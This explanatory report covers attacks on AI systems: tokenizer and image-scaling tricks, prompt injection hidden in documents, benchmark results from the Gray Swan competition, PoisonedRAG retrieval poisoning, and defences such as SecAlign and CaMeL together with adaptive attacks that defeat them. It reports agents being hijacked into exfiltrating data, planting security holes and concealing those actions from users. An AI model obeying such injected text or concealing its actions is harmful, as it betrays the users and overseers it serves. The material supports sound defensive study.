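Look-alike letters cause software to misread text that people read correctly. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different character code. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used such swaps, along with invisible characters, against systems that check claims by searching for evidence. The altered words no longer matched the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer turned them into an "unknown" token or the wrong pieces. The attack often changed names and main verbs, which made the evidence harder for the system to recognise.

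Plain misspellings can have a similar effect. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers that screen text for spam, abuse or prompt injection. The attacker adds letters to words so that the classifier's tokenizer splits them in the wrong places. Suppose a spam filter has learned to associate the word "lottery" with spam, and a spammer writes "slottery". A WordPiece tokenizer starts from the left and always takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, so it may produce "slot" and "tery", and the filter no longer receives "lottery" as a token. A Unigram tokenizer picks the most probable split of the whole word, which is likely to be "s" and "lottery".

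In tests on nine classifiers, the attack's success varied with the type of tokenizer. It worked often against WordPiece, less often against byte-pair encoding (another common type) and never against Unigram, although *TokenBreak* mentions a separate attack aimed at Unigram models. The person or language model that receives the message after the filter can still understand it. Here the difference in reading is between two pieces of software, the filter and the model it protects, and choosing a classifier with a different tokenizer reduces that difference.

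### Shrinking an image

Many systems shrink large images before a model receives them. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 1024 × 1024 pixels to 256 × 256. The simplest method, *nearest neighbour*, copies one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and ignores the other 15, so 6.25% of the original pixels determine the entire copy. An attacker can set those pixels to form a different picture or a line of text and leave the rest unchanged. A person looking at the full-size image sees at most a faint speckle.

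Smoother methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much this helps. Let $\beta$ be the factor by which the program shrinks the image in each direction, and $\sigma$ the width, in pixels, of the area that it combines into one new pixel. For a square image, the share of pixels that count is at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

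In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the common *bilinear* and *bicubic* methods have widths of 2 and 4, respectively. *Area* scaling always uses a width of $\beta$ and takes the plain average of the whole block.

| Method | Most pixels that can count, 1024 to 256 | Most pixels that can count, 4096 to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Bilinear, width 2 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Bicubic, width 4 | 100% | 6.25% |
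| Area | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can often defeat a smoother method by uploading a larger image. Bicubic shrinking of an image 4096 pixels wide uses as small a share of its pixels as nearest-neighbour shrinking of one 1024 pixels wide to the same size. Bilinear shrinking can also be weaker than the table suggests, because, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes, OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect copy single pixels at some whole-number ratios.

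Area scaling averages each block of pixels, which removes most of the attacker's advantage. Brightening one pixel by 160 steps in a block of 16 pixels raises the average by only 10, so the attacker has to change many pixels. People viewing the picture from a normal distance also see neighbouring pixels blend together, so a message that remains after averaging will usually be visible to them too.

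Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people would notice a second picture embedded in an image so that it appears when software shrinks the image. Participants mostly failed to notice it when OpenCV or TensorFlow would shrink the image by a factor of more than 5. They always noticed it in attacks on bilinear and bicubic scaling in Pillow, a library that combines pixels from a wider area as the image gets larger.

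Five years later, the image-scaling attack still worked on commercial products. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid text in an image so that it appeared only when the image was shrunk. The text made Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The tool was connected to the automation service Zapier, with settings that approved every action without asking the user. The company also demonstrated the attack on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant, Vertex AI and Genspark. It first had to work out each product's shrinking method by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and circles. The company doesn't report success rates, so its results don't show how reliable the attack is.

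*Chameleon* (2025) reports an attack that kept adjusting each image according to the target model's responses and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tried a smoother method called Lanczos. They had an image generator draw the words as broad patterns of light and dark in busy scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the message at 512 × 512 pixels but did after shrinking. The average rate across four commercial models depended heavily on the final size:

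| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size a stress test. The images changed a web agent's behaviour only about 4% of the time. The researchers compared each model's results at two sizes but didn't ask people what they saw, so people may have been able to read some of the messages.

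### Giving the model what a person sees

Most of these attacks rely on ordinary software between the file and the model, and developers can change that software. If they render each page and give the model the picture, white text, altered fonts and invisible characters no longer reach it, and a Cyrillic "а" looks like any other "a". The models would not have encountered Howard's sixth problem. Changing the extraction step cannot correct the mistake when models describe the altered panda as a dog, because the model already has the same picture as the person and the mistake comes from what the model learned.

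Liu and Ming found good evidence that rendering PDFs as images works as a defense. Gemini 3 had 12 open gaps through the API but none in Google's web chat, which seems to read short PDFs as images. The protection held when they padded the documents to 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 gaps were open, and the chat didn't notify the user of any change.

Speed is the likely reason for the switch. Rendering the pages and recognising the letters took more than 20 seconds per paper on a collection of 4,722 academic papers, or over a day in total. Liu and Ming's own scanner, which only checks the file for suspicious structures, took less than 0.3 seconds per paper.

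Rendering a document as an image also discards useful information. The text layer of a legitimate invoice contains the exact account number, but a model that reads the number from a picture may get a digit wrong. Links lose their addresses, and images lose the descriptions that authors wrote for blind readers.

A system that keeps only the extracted text or only the rendered page also loses evidence of an attack. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that extracted text no longer shows that a sentence was white or off the page, and that a check of the rendered page misses whatever is hidden in the file. A firm that reads only the rendered page is safe from a line of white text in a supplier's invoice, but it won't find out that someone put it there.

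A system could keep both versions and compare them, but the two don't always match in harmless files. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged font data in 6.8% of the academic papers. They examined 30 of the flagged papers and found nothing malicious. Most had been flagged because of a quirk in the typesetting software that scientists use. An automatic block would therefore reject many harmless papers.

Reading pages as images also exposes a system to image attacks such as perturbations and faint lettering. The resizing attack becomes possible again too, because an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 × 3,508 pixels and a system may well shrink it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), all the models tested could read words placed in a photograph of a tiger, and the larger ones also followed them as instructions.

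Attackers can combine flaws in image-resizing software with weaknesses in the model that receives the smaller image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most defences against resizing attacks fail when attackers do this. A developer who repairs the software removes the easiest attacks, which need no knowledge of the model, but can't assume that the repair will stop an attacker who studies the software and the model together.

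Rendering does not remove visible instructions. When Lian and colleagues put a single visible instruction in the middle of a Word document, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed it in all four variants of the test.

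## Tests of instructions hidden in documents

A file can look the same to everyone who opens it and still hijack a model, because the model receives text from the file in the same form as text from its user. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but how well this works depends on who writes the attack and how many times they can try.

### Why a model may obey a document

When the harness joins the system prompt, the user's request and a document such as an email into one sequence of tokens, it normally puts a *role marker* before each part. This is a special token or short string that indicates whether the text comes from the developer, the user or a tool. Let $s$ be the system prompt, $u$ the request, $d$ the email, and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ the markers in front of them. The model gives an answer $y$ the probability

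$$P_\theta(y \mid m_1, s, m_2, u, m_3, d).$$

Everything after the bar can affect the answer. The markers are tokens too, and their effect depends entirely on the trained parameters. In post-training, developers give the model examples in which it obeys text after the user's marker and treats text after a tool's marker as information. This makes the model less likely to obey the email, but no rule in the software sets that probability to zero.

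Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. A coding agent has to follow a project's installation steps, and a user may ask an assistant to work through an attached to-do list. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder.

Attackers can imitate the markers. A developer can keep genuine marker tokens out of a document, but not ordinary characters that resemble them. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that fake markers and formatting were among the most effective strategies against both the GPT and Claude families. Of the 27 strategies they identified, the one with the highest success rate was fake reasoning, written as if the model had already decided to take the harmful action. It worked in 4.3%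 of attempts, not far above the overall rate of 3.2%, so no single strategy explains most of the successes.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites insert what a visitor types, such as a name, into a database command written in the language SQL. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it. The standard fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the website sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever arrives in the gap as a value, however it is written.

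In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Filters, special training and labels around untrusted text are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises developers to limit the damage a hijacked model can do. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

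The main reply is that training works much better than this argument might suggest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The model had extra safeguards around it in that test. Without them, and with reasoning turned on, 3.7% of attempts succeeded and attackers got through at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

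Both sides could be right, because David C is asking for a guarantee and the reply is about how often attacks succeed. A model without a built-in boundary won't necessarily fail often. People don't have a separate channel for orders either, yet a careful clerk seldom obeys a stranger's letter. However, a parameterised query also stops attacks nobody has invented yet, while a measured success rate covers only the attacks someone tried.

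### How the Gray Swan competition worked

Dziemian and colleagues designed the competition's 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave feedback on the scenarios and scoring. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

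In each scenario, the attacker could fill in one space within something the agent would read, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement beside a web page. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, the attacker might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to add a security hole to the same program. Members of the public wrote the attacks, competing for $40,000 in prizes, and the website hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't favour particular targets.

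Most scenarios used two tests to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified action. A language model then scored the agent's final message to the user, and the attack passed only if the message gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Seven scenarios used only the first test and two used only the second.

The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because they count only attempts that also met the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those met the requirement, for a published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter did, so its published rate of 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions matters more to a company that would lose money whether or not the action was concealed.

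Attacks succeeded most often against agents with ordinary tools, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents using graphical interfaces and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may have been lower because those scenarios, built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The company that trained a model seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

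### Attacks that work again

After the competition, the team selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

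Successful attacks didn't always work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT families, reruns succeeded at least half the time. A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so the same email can hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next. The competition scored each attack only once, so some attacks it recorded as failures would have worked on another run.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The attacks described the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so the planted instructions looked like commands from whoever was running the simulation. An attacker who finds such a template doesn't need to start again for each new target.

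### The benchmark in two system cards

Gray Swan also collects attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, which lets it test models that didn't exist when participants wrote the attacks. The number of scenarios varies between publications. The original competition had 41, but its main results cover 37 because the team left out the opening round. The Opus 5 system card, from July 2026, uses a new set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, adds nine scenarios to those 28, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. That total matches the 37 in the original competition's main results only by coincidence.

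The scenarios in both system cards involve irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data, taking over a computer or making an unwanted payment. This table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | July, 1 try | July, 15 tries | September, 1 try | September, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
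| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Best result from another company | – | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | – | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Opus 5's rates at least doubled between July and September, although the model had the same name and Anthropic reported no change to it. The new attacks are the most likely reason. The September test also let safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but these *fallbacks* did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to attack on this benchmark. The September set seems to be harder, so comparing Opus 5's 2.0% in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September would understate the improvement.

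Fable 5.1's rate comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs. Most of the remaining weakness was in graphical interfaces, where an attacker with 15 tries had a 4.1% chance of success, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

These rates are for attacks that participants developed against other models. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several targets, which makes them stronger than average. But Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on attacks from a competition that targeted them, and it leaves such models out of the September comparison. A criminal who wanted to hijack Fable 5.1 would develop attacks against that model. Anthropic also proposed the original competition, and Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks on their own models, which could help them train later models. OpenAI and Meta took part too, so access to such data doesn't by itself explain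 Claude's lead.

Anthropic has since released another version, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. To test coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

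The September system card gives results for two versions of Shade. The older one succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning turned on. The newer one, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats this as a stress test, because real attackers can't practise on the exact situation they'll face. The result still supports David C's caution, because a model that had resisted almost all of the older version's attacks failed against most attacks once someone put more work into them.

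The newer Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Every success came from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, obeying the injected instructions. A filter meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks had sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this may overstate its resistance, since the filter probably removed the requests with the most aggressive attacks. Users get the whole system, however, and the filter made that system easier for a stranger to take over.

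Reasoning before acting has had no consistent effect on attack success. When the model reasoned first, the newer Shade succeeded about half as often against Claude Sonnet 5 (19.47% with reasoning, 40.30% without) but slightly more often against Opus 5 (90.93% with, 84.94% without). The July system card had shown little difference for either model in coding, but Gray Swan later found that reasoning had been left on in the "without thinking" runs. Correcting the error raised the success rate against Opus 5 without reasoning in graphical interfaces from 0.39% to 3.57%.

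### What repeated tries show

If an attacker's tries against Opus 5 on the July benchmark were independent, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries would be

$$1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%.$$

The reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% after 15 tries. The gap is much wider for models with higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan test. The last row of the table repeats VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface.

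| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Expected if tries were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The reported rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success on one try in scenario $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over $n$ scenarios. Then, for $k$ tries,

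$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

and for more than one try the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally hard. Extra tries quickly use up the easy scenarios and then achieve little in the hard ones.

Anthropic's July results for graphical interfaces are an extreme example of uneven success across scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in a single scenario, where Shade's success rate was 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about nine scenarios would have contained at least one success.

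The figures for Opus 4.6 probably come from a test of the same size, since 11 of 14 is 78.6% and 8 of 14 is 57.1%, the rate with safeguards. If so, all 200 tries failed in three scenarios. If each try had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion, so those three scenarios must have been far harder than average. The test is also small enough that a different outcome in one scenario would change the result by seven percentage points.

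An attacker who has failed 50 times with one agent should therefore try a different task or a different company's agent. An agent with an average attack success rate of 0.54% might have a small weakness in every task or a serious one in a single task, and its developer needs results for each scenario to know which.

### One email to thousands of inboxes

A criminal can also make one try against each of many people. Suppose that an attacker sends an email to 10,000 people whose assistants all use the same model, and that each assistant has a 0.2% chance of obeying it. On average, the attacker hijacks

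$$10{,}000 \times 0.002 = 20$$

assistants. With 1,000 recipients the average is two, and the chance of at least one success is about 86% if the tries are independent. A rate that looks excellent for a single user still leaves the attacker with some victims, at almost no cost.

The 0.2% success rate is an average over 1,130 attacks, which may differ as much as the scenarios do. At one extreme, each attack works on 0.2% of runs, and at the other, two or three always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and tries it on 10,000 targets would average 20 victims in both cases, but in the second case would usually get none and occasionally get all 10,000.

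Real attackers can open an account with the same assistant, test emails on their own inbox and send only one that works. In the competition, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time in the same scenario. If that were also true of real inboxes, a tested email could hijack thousands of assistants, instead of the 20 for an email picked at random.

Real inboxes differ from one another more than reruns of one scenario do, though. The competition's attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. A real recipient may ask for something the attacker didn't expect, connect different tools or never ask the assistant about that email. Sending thousands of copies also gives the email provider more chances to notice and block them. Anthropic's warning that the same email "sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes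 it" describes the worst case, in which an attack that works once works everywhere. The number of victims could be anywhere from none to nearly all, and a benchmark average can't narrow that range much.

If someone received a different attack of this strength every day for a year, and the attacks were independent, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one would succeed. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the attempts early. Logging wouldn't help against an attacker who had done all the refining on a private account.

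### False statements instead of instructions

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. If the attacker can add documents to a *retrieval store*, the collection a system searches for passages to give the model, a false statement may be enough. A model that ignores every planted instruction can still repeat the statement, because the user asked it to answer from the documents.

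Zou, Geng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack called PoisonedRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using retrieved passages. The search software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. A planted passage therefore has to rank near the top for the chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers built each passage from two parts. In the simpler version of the attack, the first part was the question itself, which made the passage a close match. The second part was text, written by a language model, that supported the false answer.

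The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five such passages for each question, in stores that held millions of others. The systems normally retrieved five passages, so the planted ones could fill every place. Legitimate documents offer less protection in retrieval than in training, where they dilute a false claim, because they have no effect unless they rank among the few that the model receives.

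The attacker needed to know roughly what the user would ask, but someone who wants to affect what a company's assistant says about one product can guess the likely questions fairly easily. The test questions also had short factual answers. A system that retrieved more passages, or preferred sources its owner trusted, would be harder to mislead.

The boundary between a false statement and an instruction isn't always clear. In the building firm's invoice, the hidden line might read "Our bank details have changed", followed by a new account number. That line contains no instruction, and an honest supplier who had changed banks would write the same thing, but an agent that believes it will send the money to the attacker.

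A low attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle false documents. The benchmark mostly scores harmful actions, and developers can improve on it by training models not to follow instructions from untrusted sources. To reject a false bank account or a false product claim, a system needs other information to check it against. Attacks are easiest on questions where the store contains little else, like the data voids in the chatbot audits of the Pravda network.

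## Tests of defences

Developers can train a model to resist attacks, screen what it reads, restrict what untrusted text can make it do, or protect its training data. Most published defences did well in their inventors' own tests, which usually used existing attacks. Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have applied a stricter test, assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works and can design an attack around it.

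### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks text by its source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then web pages and other tool results. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, in which the correct answer follows the higher-ranked source. A model can still carry out a document's installation steps if the user asks it to, because the document and the request don't conflict. Many attacks still worked after this training. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests of GPT-4o-mini in which attacks that combined known tricks scored 0.68 and 0.75, where 1 means every attack worked.

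*StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from data more sharply. A conventional program puts the developer's instruction in one part of the prompt and the data in another, separates them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers fine-tune a model on prompts in this format. Some of the examples have an extra instruction in the data part, and they train the model to ignore it.

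*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model which answer to avoid. In one example, the real instruction is to write a Python function, and the data part describes the function (it should check whether a number is prime) and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one is about dinosaurs. Software can build such pairs by joining existing training examples, so nobody has to label them. Training uses direct preference optimisation. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the model before this training. The loss is

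$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both methods cut the success of handwritten attacks to nearly 0%, and SecAlign did the same for computer-optimised attacks. The paper also reports an attack designed around the models' internal structure that broke both defences. Narisetty and colleagues put its success rate at up to 85–95%.

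### Screening what comes in and what goes out

A detector, which leaves the main model unchanged, is usually a small classifier that scores incoming text. The software around it deletes or blocks any text that looks like an injection.

Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity. Attention Tracker, for example, measures whether the model's attention moves from the user's instruction to something in the data. Its scores perfectly separated attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks. But Narisetty and colleagues report that it missed 69% of attacks on a different test, and all of them when the attacker simply added separator tokens.

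MELON, a defence from 2025, checks an agent's actions by running the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the document, because the user's request was missing from the second run. Data Sentinel, from the same year, tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the document has probably interfered.

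Plain code can also check the output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the developer knew in advance which secrets to look for, as with exact matching in data-loss prevention. A filter could not detect wrong bank accounts this way, because nobody can list them all.

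### Attacks designed around the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, including StruQ, MELON, Data Sentinel and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Four others were detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Two relied on the wording of the prompt: *spotlighting*, which puts markers around untrusted text, and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after it. The last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defended against jailbreaks.

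The team searched for attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the highest-scoring texts to produce the next batch. In one version, the team used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In another, a language model altered and recombined the most successful attacks. The team also tried attacks computed from gradients, which were less reliable on text, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

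| Defence | Success of earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Close to 0% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Attacks got past three of the detectors more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, such as a company policy that required an extra step, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked harmless documents. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about the defence. When given full details of the defence, the search found text that had a different effect when the agent was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

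These attackers had as much computing power as they wanted and often saw the detector's confidence score, which a criminal normally wouldn't see. The results show that someone can break the defences, but not how often this will happen. People broke 100% of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search, but a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bypassed eight defences, each more than half the time. The expertise needed for such attacks is also becoming easier to obtain. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out how each operated, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

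### Why training on attacks works better for images

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, also trains a model on attacks, and it has held up far better. It chooses the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $J$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The training software repeats the search as the parameters change, so the network always trains on attacks against its current version rather than a fixed list it could memorise.

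StruQ and Meta SecAlign trained on attacks prepared mostly in advance, an approach that had also failed for images. By contrast, an image network adversarially trained in 2018 still classifies 44% of altered test images correctly under the strongest known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think the use of attacks prepared in advance explains the difference.

The inner search in adversarial training takes relatively little computation for images. With ten small gradient steps, each update to the parameters takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Text is harder to search because one word can't be changed into another through small gradient steps. GCG, a standard method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a single attack of 20 tokens. Repeating that for every training example would take too much computation to be practical, so a more efficient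 search for text attacks might help defenders as much as attackers.

Adversarial training costs accuracy on ordinary images, 7.6 percentage points on average in Bunzel's comparison, and it protects only against the kind of change used in training. *Randomised smoothing*, which Li and colleagues list as the other main defence, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the label. It comes with a proof. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the winning label has a share $p > 1/2$ of the votes, no change shorter than

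$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability $p$. For $s = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers, that is about one and a half brightness steps out of 255, well short of the usual limit of eight. In practice the software estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

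### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the email

Developers can limit what planted instructions can make an agent do, instead of trying to recognise the instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this with two language models and ordinary code. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

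1. A *privileged* model, which receives the user's request but never the email, writes a short program: fetch the latest email, get Bob's address from it, send a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that its content is untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
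4. The interpreter marks that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is already on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model cannot send email, and the program has no forwarding step. A cleverer attacker would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. That would have worked against Willison's earlier 2023 design, which also used two models but did not track where values came from. CaMeL's check in the last step stops this attack unless the user approves the address without looking.

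The guarantee covers actions, so an email can't add a step to the program or supply a recipient that the rules forbid, however an attacker words it. The guarantee depends on someone writing good rules for every tool and keeping them up to date, and on the user's request being safe. If a user pastes in a doctored snippet from a website, the privileged model receives it as part of a trusted request.

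CaMeL's designers also found *side channels*, which leak secrets without anyone sending them directly. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits.

CaMeL's effect on task completion and token use depends on the task and the model. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL struggles most with tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says. For example, if a user asks for everything on a to-do list to be done, the privileged model can't write a program to do it because it has no access to the list.

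### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines several items, the result is trusted only if every item was, and only people who could read every item may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read an email, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read a report, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

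Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. An agent whose context contains untrusted text can't take a consequential action, and it can't send data to anyone outside the list of readers. These are modern versions of the Biba and Bell-LaPadula rules, and they have the same problem as the low-water-mark rule, since one email from a stranger restricts the agent for the rest of the session.

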